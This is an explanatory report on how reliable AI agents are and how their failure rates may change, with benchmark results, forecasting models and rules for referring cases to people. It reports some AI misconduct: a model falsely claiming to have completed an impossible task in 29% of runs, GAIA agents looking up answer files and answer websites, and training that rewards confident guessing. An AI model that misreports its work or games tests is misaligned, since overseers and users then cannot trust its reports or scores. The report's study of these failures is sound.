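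Results on GAIA are better evidence that some models have become less overconfident. GPT-5.2 got only 33.2% of the tasks right. An agent with the same accuracy that always claimed 90% confidence would have scored 0.43 on calibration, but GPT-5.2 scored 0.81. Rabanser and colleagues found the strongest calibration among Claude models, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

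Discrimination has improved less consistently. It generally rose on the customer-service tasks, perhaps because the simulated customer's replies give the agent a clue about how it is doing, but on GAIA it fell from 0.80 for GPT-5.2 to 0.76 for GPT-5.5. A model can therefore get better at estimating how often it succeeds without getting better at recognizing which tasks it failed.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on the customer-service tasks would rise if they excluded the results an agent was least confident in. For most agents, this worked no better than excluding results at random. It worked modestly better only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

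### Fewer broken rules, but wrong refunds remain

Rule-following improved the most. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its customer-service runs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.5. The last two differ by a single run. The rules prohibited changing a booking without authorization, charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping identity checks and giving in to customers who pressed for an exception. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. GPT-4o, an older model, identified the violations, so the counts are rough.

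Larger models did better than smaller ones on calibration, robustness and safety, but often no better on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents used much the same types of action each time but in a different order. The order may not matter when an agent is only looking things up, but at a bank, a customer can lose her eligibility if the agent closes one account before opening another.

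Models also remain sensitive to wording. On GAIA, GPT-5.2 kept only 73% of its normal accuracy when requests were reworded, and GPT-5.5 kept 91%. Most leading models lost little accuracy on reworded airline tasks, where a slightly misread request still leads to one of a few possible actions. On GAIA, the same misreading can start an agent on an entirely different web search. Nearly all the models coped well when tools timed out or returned errors, and they tended to handle these faults better than reworded requests.

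### What the dashboard adds

In late 2026, the dashboard still covered the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is more dependable. Princeton University reports that the models it added during 2026 were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. However, GPT-5.5's overall GAIA score was 0.79, up from 0.72 for the basic GPT-5.2 entry, mostly because it handled failing tools better. The Princeton team may have been comparing it with GPT-5.2 at the medium reasoning setting instead.

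The final version of the study also corrects the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula scored a task zero unless every run had the same outcome, so an agent that passed four times in five got no credit. The older scores for the airline tasks in Princeton University's *Benchmark*, such as 0.69 for an agent with 32.1% accuracy and 0.50 for one with 78.5%, are therefore too low. The less accurate agent would still score higher under the new formula, because the other agent's score could rise to at most 0.68.

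The other problem was that agents could find the answers to GAIA. They could open a file containing the answer and tell from file names which benchmark they were taking, and many went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers closed all three routes before producing the final results.

### Is reliability just accuracy by another name?

One objection to the study is that it used only two benchmarks and, on each, only one program for connecting the models to their tools. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other programs could give quite different results. When their group ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with Anthropic's Claude Code, the model did far better than with the group's own program, though corrections to the grading explain part of the gain. The researchers plan to repeat the reliability tests with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

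Critics can also object that the study finds little connection between reliability and accuracy because its measures are designed to separate the two. Consistency is the clearest example, since an agent that fails every time scores well on it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that there are other ways to separate reliability from accuracy, and that consistency isn't always desirable, because somebody who wants ideas for a party doesn't want the same list every time. The second concession matters little for the services in this report, because a customer who asks whether she qualifies for a refund wants the same answer every time.

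A deeper objection is that an agent that is always right must also be consistent, so better models will eventually solve the problem without any special effort. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only near perfect accuracy. The arithmetic supports them. If an agent's average accuracy is a, and a is at least 50%, then

outcome consistency ≥ (2a − 1)².

An agent with 80% accuracy could have a consistency score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Accuracy therefore guarantees high consistency only when failures are rare. At lower accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ widely in consistency.

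They add that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents will probably stay well short of perfect accuracy on them. But the requests a bank's assistant handles need not get harder as benchmarks do. If the bank limits the assistant to balance inquiries and card replacements, its accuracy on those requests may well become high enough to make it consistent too. Their reply is more convincing for an assistant that takes on difficult new tasks.

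### Why a better model may guess more

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models hallucinate, or make plausible but false statements, because developers train and grade them in ways that reward guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They compare a model to a student who loses nothing by guessing at a hard exam question.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets ten right and scores 70, but it also gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between them by score will release the second model.

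Penalizing wrong answers would discourage models from guessing when they are unsure. With a one-point penalty, a model would gain from guessing only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, that threshold would rise to 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the maintainers of the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, because if they only added another hallucination test, the other benchmarks would still reward guessing.

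In September 2025, a member of the Princeton team reported that GPT-5 guessed less than OpenAI's older model o3 on AssistantBench, a test of web searching, and that a larger share of the answers it gave were right (the post appears in Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*). But o3 ranks first on Princeton's leaderboard for that test, with 38.8% to GPT-5's 35.2%. The gap is small and could be chance, but a bank that looked only at the ranking would choose the model that guesses more.

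Later stages of training can add to the problem. Developers often train a model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hesitant one. A model can therefore earn more reward for an invented answer than for "I don't know". Using another language model as the judge can make this worse.

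Failure rates can fall a long way even if, as some researchers think, no amount of training will remove hallucinations completely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input, but the proof doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about a bank's overdraft fee. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If so, models have some of the information they need to decide when to decline a question, and developers could reward them for using it.

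### Factual errors in later models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that larger models, and models trained more to follow instructions, avoided fewer questions. They gave wrong answers to some of the questions that older models had declined. A user might therefore see more false statements even though the model also gave more correct ones.

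Later models don't all follow that pattern. GPT-5 guessed less than o3, and recent Claude models have become better calibrated. But the differences between companies remain large. AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 expert questions in fields such as law, health and business, measures how often a model that fails to answer correctly gives a wrong answer, rather than a partly wrong one or a refusal. This "hallucination rate" was about 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

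These figures cover only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of those, so it rarely declines when it lacks the answer. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 34 wrong and declines six. Its hallucination rate is 34 out of 40, or 85%. Another answers only 50 correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 32, for a rate of 36%. The first is more accurate, but its users get nearly twice as many false answers. A bank that can refer the declined questions to staff might reasonably prefer the second.

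### What an update can break

A new version can also fail at things the old one did well. Suppose an assistant fails on 100 of 1,000 kinds of request, and the bank has learned to send those 100 to staff. An update cuts the failures to 80. If the new failures are unrelated to the old ones, about 72 of them will be kinds of request that used to work, which the bank won't be sending to staff. The model is better on average, but customers may be worse off until the bank finds the new failures.

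In practice, two versions will probably share many weaknesses, so the number of new failures should be lower. An average score can't show that number, so a bank would have to run both versions on the same requests and count the ones that only the old version handled correctly.

Updates can change a model's honesty as well as its accuracy. Apollo Research gave models an impossible programming task, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of runs, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. This is an unusual test, so the 29% rate may not apply to ordinary work. But a bank that had relied on the older model's reports of finished jobs would have reason to check the newer model's reports.

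### Stable tasks and widening ones

Over the years, check readers left fewer checks for operators to handle, and face matchers made fewer errors. It helped that their tasks stayed much the same. Reading a check was the same task in 2001 as in 1996, so engineers could keep working on the same mistakes. These tasks aren't completely stable, though, because forgers adapt.

Companies give assistants harder work as the assistants improve, so assistants have had less time on any one task. The tests have become harder too, moving from the shop orders and flight bookings of τ-bench to the bank policies of τ-Banking. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 lines of business. The best agent, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%.

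Those pass rates are lower than GPT-5.5's on the airline tasks, even though the models are newer, because the work is much harder. Similarly, the overall failure rate of a bank's AI assistant can stay flat while it becomes more reliable at balance inquiries, if it also starts handling disputes and loan applications.

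## How are failure rates expected to change from here?

An AI agent's failure rate on a short, fixed banking task might halve every four months if the fastest recent trend in software work continued and applied to banking. However, the software results fit a slower decline better, and there is little evidence that either pace holds for customer service. Total failures can rise even as the failure rate on a fixed task falls, because companies give AI systems more cases and harder ones.

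### What a time horizon measures

Many projections start from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR timed hired professionals on most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve relating success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

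*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very rough, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and they could no longer show its limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

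*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that models complete with a given success rate. Tasks completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those completed 50% of the time, but both lengths doubled about every seven months. More recently, the doubling time has been about four months. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. Researchers asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff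 found none of the designs useful.

### The half-life model

A bank needs success rates far above 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate them from the 50% horizon. Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If that risk is λ per minute, its chance of getting through t minutes is e^(−λt). At the 50% horizon, T50, this chance is one half, so λ = ln 2 ÷ T50 and

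chance of success = 2^(−t/T50).

T50 then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a T50 of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

For a task much shorter than the horizon, the failure rate is about 0.69 × t/T50, so it halves whenever the horizon doubles. An agent with a five-hour horizon would fail about 1.1% of five-minute tasks, and one with a ten-hour horizon about 0.6%. The horizon for any other success rate p is

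T_p = T50 × ln(1/p) ÷ ln 2.

From this formula, one can calculate how long a high-reliability horizon takes to reach the length that the 50% horizon has today:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
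| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 24 months | 43 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 38 months | 66 months |

If an AI model completes an eight-hour task half the time today, its successors about three years from now would complete it 999 times in 1,000, provided the faster pace continued and the half-life model were right.

### Predicted and measured 80% horizons

Under the model, an 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The ratio was close to that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent when Ord wrote, but not for two later AI models. The 50% horizons for those two come from notes METR published in January and March 2026.

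| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | About 1 h 10 min |

The half-life model predicts that Opus 4.5 will fail about 6% of the time on a 27-minute task, but the measured failure rate is 20%. The model therefore underestimates failures on the shorter tasks, which matter most to a bank, by a factor of three.

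Part of this gap may come from the measurements. According to the March note, models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens METR's fitted curve and so lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. The human times are also noisy, and one attempt in five is off by more than a factor of about three. Correcting for this noise gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. The half-life model would then predict an 80% horizon of 2 hours 27 minutes, still about twice the corrected estimate.

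Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve that lets the risk change during the task:

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

When k = 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. These findings persuaded Ord, who proposed the half-life model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he now thinks that agents probably don't have a constant risk of failure, and he estimates k at around 0.6 for most of them.

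This change affects forecasts a lot. On short tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the failure rate by about 2^(−k). With k = 0.6, a doubling cuts failures by about a third instead of half, so if the horizon doubles every four months, halving the failure rate takes nearly seven months. The 99.9% horizon is then almost 16 doublings behind the 50% horizon, which is more than five years at the same pace.

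Even this forecast depends on which curve is fitted to the results, and the data can't settle that. Hamilton's curve fits about as well as METR's but gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long, so Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR points out that every model's 99% horizon would then be measured as zero.

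### Risky minutes or hard tasks?

A falling risk of failure in Hamilton's curve doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about 97 minutes, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is only about 20 minutes, even though the risk is constant within every task.

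Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point and argues that researchers need repeated runs of the same tasks to learn more. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the risk were constant, the 50% horizon for succeeding on four out of four attempts would be four times shorter than for a single attempt. In an analysis that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that failures are concentrated in particular tasks. In a reanalysis, Zhao finds no evidence that risk falls within a task, and some signs that it rises for several leading models. The paper is a single-author preprint, produced largely with AI assistants, and its results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

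METR observed the same concentration directly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A longer horizon may therefore mean that models now succeed at some kinds of task they used to fail, which would help a bank only if its own tasks are among them.

Difficulty also does not rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found hardly any increase between those that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The half-life model predicts that a capable agent will fail a three-minute task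 about a seventh as often as a 20-minute one, but among METR's tasks the two would be about equally hard.

### From software to bank customers

The results on τ-Banking, a test set at a fictional bank, show how badly a software horizon can predict performance elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 24.7% of the tasks. Its 50% horizon on software tasks is 4 hours 49 minutes, so the half-life model would predict that score for tasks that take a person nearly ten hours. A trained bank employee is very unlikely to need that long to close one account and open another.

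Conversation is one likely reason. METR wrote in January that none of its tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person. A bank's assistant, by contrast, has to find out what the customer wants and whether she is telling the truth. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR acknowledges, including that a program can score every task and that few tasks penalize mistakes. A coding agent can run its program, see an error message and try again, but an agent that refunds a fee against the bank's policy may see no sign of its mistake because the customer simply thanks it. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled most where they had no clear feedback or had to seek out the relevant information themselves.

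Horizons also vary between fields. According to METR, they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Yet METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving. If customer service improved at the same pace from a much lower starting point, the forecast improvements would still come, but later. A 40-fold to 100-fold gap is five to seven doublings, or about two years if horizons double every four months.

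Data from real work inside AI companies are less favorable than projections from benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark projections gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and OpenAI's figure grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than such projections implied. The comparison is imperfect because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and because METR's task lengths assume a person who is new to the project, while an expert might take a tenth of the time. But even a tenfold difference wouldn't account for the whole gap.

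These two kinds of evidence give very different dates for a model that completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours at that success rate in early 2026, so one more doubling could have produced such a model within the year. If the starting point is instead 16 minutes of real work at OpenAI in October 2026, reaching eight hours would take about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace and almost three years at the slower one. Neither date applies to eight hours of serving customers, because that is a series of short, separate requests rather than one long task.

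Researchers also disagree about whether the pace will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, one stage of training, takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. METR describes an opposing argument that growth must eventually speed up, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have an unlimited horizon. How sharply growth would speed up is a guess, and in one well-known forecast, changing that guess alone can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

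### How long does another nine take?

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving software, has argued that each added nine takes about as much work as the last. If so, the work that raises success from 90% to 99% removes nine failures in every hundred attempts, but about the same amount of work removes fewer than one when it raises success from 99% to 99.9%.

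This implies the same shape of curve as the half-life model, although it sounds more pessimistic. If each nine takes equal work and developers do the same amount of work each year, the failure rate falls by the same proportion each year, as it does when the horizon doubles steadily. The time each nine takes can still differ greatly between the two. A nine is a tenfold cut in failures, or 3.3 halvings, which takes 13 months if the rate halves every four months (22 months with the correction for k = 0.6) and 6.6 years if it halves every two years.

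Evidence from these services suggests the slower end of this range. Arun Vemury's round figure for facial recognition, a tenfold cut in a decade, amounts to one halving every three years. On the Princeton group's airline tasks, the failure rate fell from about 80% to 20% in roughly two years, or one halving a year, and the gains in overall reliability were smaller. That comparison overstates the improvement because it sets a small early model against a large recent one. A bank that planned on three years for the next tenfold cut in its failure rate would be closer to this record than one that planned on 13 months.

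Time horizons at 50% and 80% success are weak evidence about progress to 99% reliability and beyond. An agent may get from 80% to 95% by learning to handle common requests, and then face a long list of rare problems, such as a customer with two accounts in different names. Each may need its own fix, and a test with a few hundred tasks would contain hardly any of them.

### What can keep a failure rate up

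A better system won't necessarily fail less often, because its operator can use the improvement for something else. A2iA's newer check readers, for example, accepted more documents at the same 1% error rate, so banks could save on staff instead of reducing errors. Banks can similarly give assistants harder requests, such as disputes, as they improve. The overall failure rate may then rise even if the assistants get better at every kind of request.

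Fraud is different because forgers adapt to the checks. They can try several methods, keep the one that works and sell it to others. Suppose a document checker misses 1% of crude forgeries and 20% of good ones. If one forgery in ten is good, it misses 2.9% overall. The vendor then halves both error rates, but forgers get better image generators and half of their documents are now good. The checker now misses just over 5% overall, so its false acceptance rate has nearly doubled despite the upgrade.

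False rejections may fall more steadily than false acceptances, because honest applicants don't adapt to the checks as attackers do. A forecast of false acceptances has to cover the attackers' tools as well as the checker, and the same advances in AI can improve both. Forecasts of error rates in reading retinal photographs are safer, since the disease doesn't change its appearance to avoid detection.

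Failure rates can also rise without any fraud, because documents and rules change. If a checker rejects 2% of genuine licenses with the old design but 30% of those with a new one, its overall false rejection rate rises to 4.8% when one applicant in ten has the new license. The rate falls after the vendor updates the software, then rises again at the next redesign. Likewise, an assistant that has learned a bank's fees perfectly will give wrong answers when the fees change, unless someone has updated the documents it reads.

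Mistakes in those documents put a floor under the failure rate. If a share f of answers is wrong because of the bank's own records, and a further share m because of the model, then after n halvings of the model's errors

failure rate = f + m/2^n.

If f is 0.5% and m is 2%, halving m four times reduces the total failure rate from 2.5% to about 0.6%. Customers then see only a fourfold drop in failures, even though the model's own errors have fallen 16-fold. To reduce the total much further, the bank would have to correct its records, and a more capable model may not help with that.

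### Lower rates and more failures

The number of people harmed depends on the failure rate and on how many cases the system handles. Suppose an assistant handles a million requests a year and fails at 2% of them, which is 20,000 failures. If the failure rate halves while use triples, it fails at 1% of three million requests, and total failures rise by half to 30,000. The total falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. When a doubling of the horizon cuts the failure rate by a third, use can grow by 50% before the total starts to rise.

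A larger number of failures by the assistant can still be an improvement if somebody else handled the added requests before. If clerks handled the other two million and also made mistakes in 2% of them, the old total was 60,000 failures, and moving everything to the assistant halved it. If the added requests are new, from people who would otherwise have asked nobody, the extra 10,000 failures are a real increase, which the bank has to weigh against the help the other new customers received.

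## When should a case be passed to a person?

A system should pass a case to a person when the expected harm from its own mistakes is greater than the expected harm from the person's mistakes plus the cost of the person's time. If mistakes are very serious, the decision depends almost entirely on which of the two is more likely to be right. In a Dutch study of old mammograms, software that deferred to radiologists when uncertain could have decided 38% of cases alone with almost no change in results. In a test of language models on patients' records, even the most confident answers were less accurate than the researchers assumed human reviewers to be.

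### The referral rule

The rule began with machines that read characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the recognition system that best balanced them. In 1970, Chow worked out when a system should reject a case rather than risk an error, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). Check readers were an early commercial use of the idea.

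Let q be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, L the cost of an error, h the cost of having a person handle the case, and r the person's own error rate on such cases. If the system decides, the expected cost is qL. If the person decides, it is h + rL. Referral is cheaper when qL > h + rL, or

q > h/L + r.

Chow's rule compares the system's expected loss with a fixed penalty for declining to decide. The version above also counts the person's mistakes, as later research does. For example, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows the penalty for deferring to include both a fixed amount and an extra amount when the expert is wrong.

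Here are two illustrative cases:

| | Check | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error (L) | $100 | $50,000 |
| Cost of human handling (h) | $0.50 | $50 |
| Person's error rate (r) | 1% | 5% |
| h/L | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Refer if the chance of error is above | 1.5% | 5.1% |

A diagnostic error costs 500 times as much, yet the system can accept a higher risk of error before referring the case, because the doctor is wrong five times as often as the clerk. Halving the cost of the doctor's time would lower the referral threshold only from 5.1% to 5.05%, while halving the doctor's error rate would lower it to 2.6%. When errors are costly, a hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its doctors are on these cases far more than what their time costs.

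The relevant error rate is the person's rate on referred cases, which are usually the hard ones. A clerk who misreads 1% of all checks might misread 4% of those the software is unsure about. The threshold for referral would then be 4.5% instead of 1.5%, and a bank that kept the lower threshold would pay for some reviews that made errors more likely.

The cost of an error can also vary by case. The check threshold rises to 3.5% if a misreading costs $20 and falls to just over 1% if it costs $10,000, but it can't fall below the clerk's own error rate.

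Some systems make two kinds of error with different costs. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, under which a case should be passed to a person when the expected loss from the system's decision is higher than the cost of passing it on. Suppose an assistant is about to tell one patient to wait, with a 1% chance of a $50,000 mistake, and another to go to the hospital, with a 20% chance of a $1,000 mistake. The expected losses are $500 and $200. If passing either patient to a nurse costs $300, including the nurse's own mistakes, only the first patient should go to the nurse, even though the advice to the second is 20 times as likely to be wrong.

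### Error against the share of cases handled

A system can handle the cases it is most confident about and pass the rest to a person. A risk–coverage curve shows how well this can work by plotting the error rate on the cases the system handles against their share of the total. If the system is wrong on 27.5% of all cases and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the curve is flat at 27.5%. If the system is instead always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, it can handle 72.5% of the cases without a mistake.

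Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this curve for 16 AI systems. They gave each system 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system had to search the record, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also had to state its confidence. These results come from half of the cases:

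| System | Wrong, all cases | Wrong, most confident half | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.5% | 16.3% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.1% | 25.5% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 33.6% | 20.2% | 0.71 |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate overall, but Sonnet 5 makes fewer mistakes on the half of its answers it is most confident in. Qwen 3.7 Plus is much less accurate than GPT-5.4 overall but slightly more accurate on its most confident half. Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.12) with discrimination, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't use an accuracy ranking to choose a system that refers the right cases.

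### Why the rule needs calibration and discrimination

Suppose a check reader misreads 100 of 1,000 checks, and the bank sends clerks the 300 checks with the lowest confidence scores. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the clerks receive about 30 misread checks and 270 correctly read ones, and about 70 errors get through. If every misread check had a lower score than every correctly read one, the clerks would receive all 100 misread checks.

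Calibration matters because the rule compares the estimated chance of error with a fixed threshold. If a check reader's estimated chance of error is 1% but the real chance is 5%, it will keep checks that it should refer to a person at a threshold of 1.5%. A bank can often correct this by comparing the estimates with results on past checks and adjusting them to match. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because adjusting the estimates doesn't show which checks were misread.

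An estimated chance of error only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If the threshold is below 3%, a check with a 3% chance of error goes to a clerk, and so does one with a 30% chance. But mistakes near the threshold can change where a case goes, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. A bank could, for example, require more confidence before accepting a passport as genuine than before rejecting it as forged.

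### How much review the language models needed

Chatrath and colleagues then asked how many cases each system would have to refer for the system and its reviewers together to be right at least 76% of the time. They calculated

combined accuracy = share kept × accuracy on those cases + share referred × reviewers' accuracy.

Each threshold was chosen on 375 cases and tested on the other 375. A system passed only if its lower 95% confidence bound was at least 76%.

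| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases referred | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Combined accuracy | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Errors among unreviewed answers | 16% | 22% |

The last row follows from the formula. GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work and still left more errors in the unreviewed answers. With Sonnet 5, unreviewed answers account for about four-fifths of the remaining errors.

The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the systems' confidence scores are round numbers, which leaves few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values and could meet the target only by referring every case. Qwen 3.7 Plus had to refer 61.9% of cases because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required. MiniMax M3 had to refer 33.9%, although the two were equally accurate and Qwen had better discrimination.

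A threshold that works on one set of cases may fail on the next. GLM-5.2 referred only 10.9% of cases and reached 76.2% in the test, but the lower bound on that figure was 72.5%, so it did not pass. Across a range of targets, only 46% of thresholds passed when they were set to meet the target exactly, compared with 95% when they were set to aim five percentage points higher.

All these figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Nobody reviewed the referred cases, and real reviewers might do worse on them. If the assumption is right, though, the hospital would have to refer almost every case when errors are costly. The referral threshold would be just over 10%, and no system's most confident answers had an error rate that low at any confidence threshold the researchers observed. If the hospital accepted more errors, software could still save it money.

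### Mammograms that software can decide alone

Medical imaging offers a more favorable example. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 screening mammograms from Utrecht. For each mammogram, the software estimated the probability of cancer and separately measured the uncertainty of its assessment. When the uncertainty was low, the software alone decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. The researchers used data from half of the women to set the thresholds and data from the other half to test them.

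| | Software and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Exams decided by software alone | 38% | 0% |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.6 | 6.7 |

The measure of uncertainty identified the harder exams. The software's discrimination between women with and without cancer was 0.96 for certain results and 0.87 for uncertain ones. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so they would have gone to radiologists more often.

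The software would also have cleared, with high confidence, a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer that radiologists had found, although the first of her two radiologists had missed it too. The difference of 0.1 cancers per 1,000 amounts to about two in the test half, too few to rule out a small loss. Because the exams were old, the study couldn't show how many extra cancers doctors would have found by testing the women whom only the software flagged for recall.

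Software would have made about 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that having radiologists review those exams too may be more acceptable. By these figures, that would add only four or five exams per 1,000, so the hospital would keep nearly all the savings.

Researchers tested a similar approach in a trial with more than 31,000 women. Software cleared the low-risk exams and radiologists read the rest, about a third of the total. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. The radiologists also had AI support on the exams they read, so neither change can be attributed to referral alone.

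### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't reflect how accurate the reviewer is on each kind of case. Suppose software misreads 10% of checks with messy handwriting and 10% of checks with altered amounts. A clerk misreads 1% of the messy checks but 15% of the altered ones. The bank should refer only the messy checks to the clerk, even though the software's confidence is the same for both kinds.

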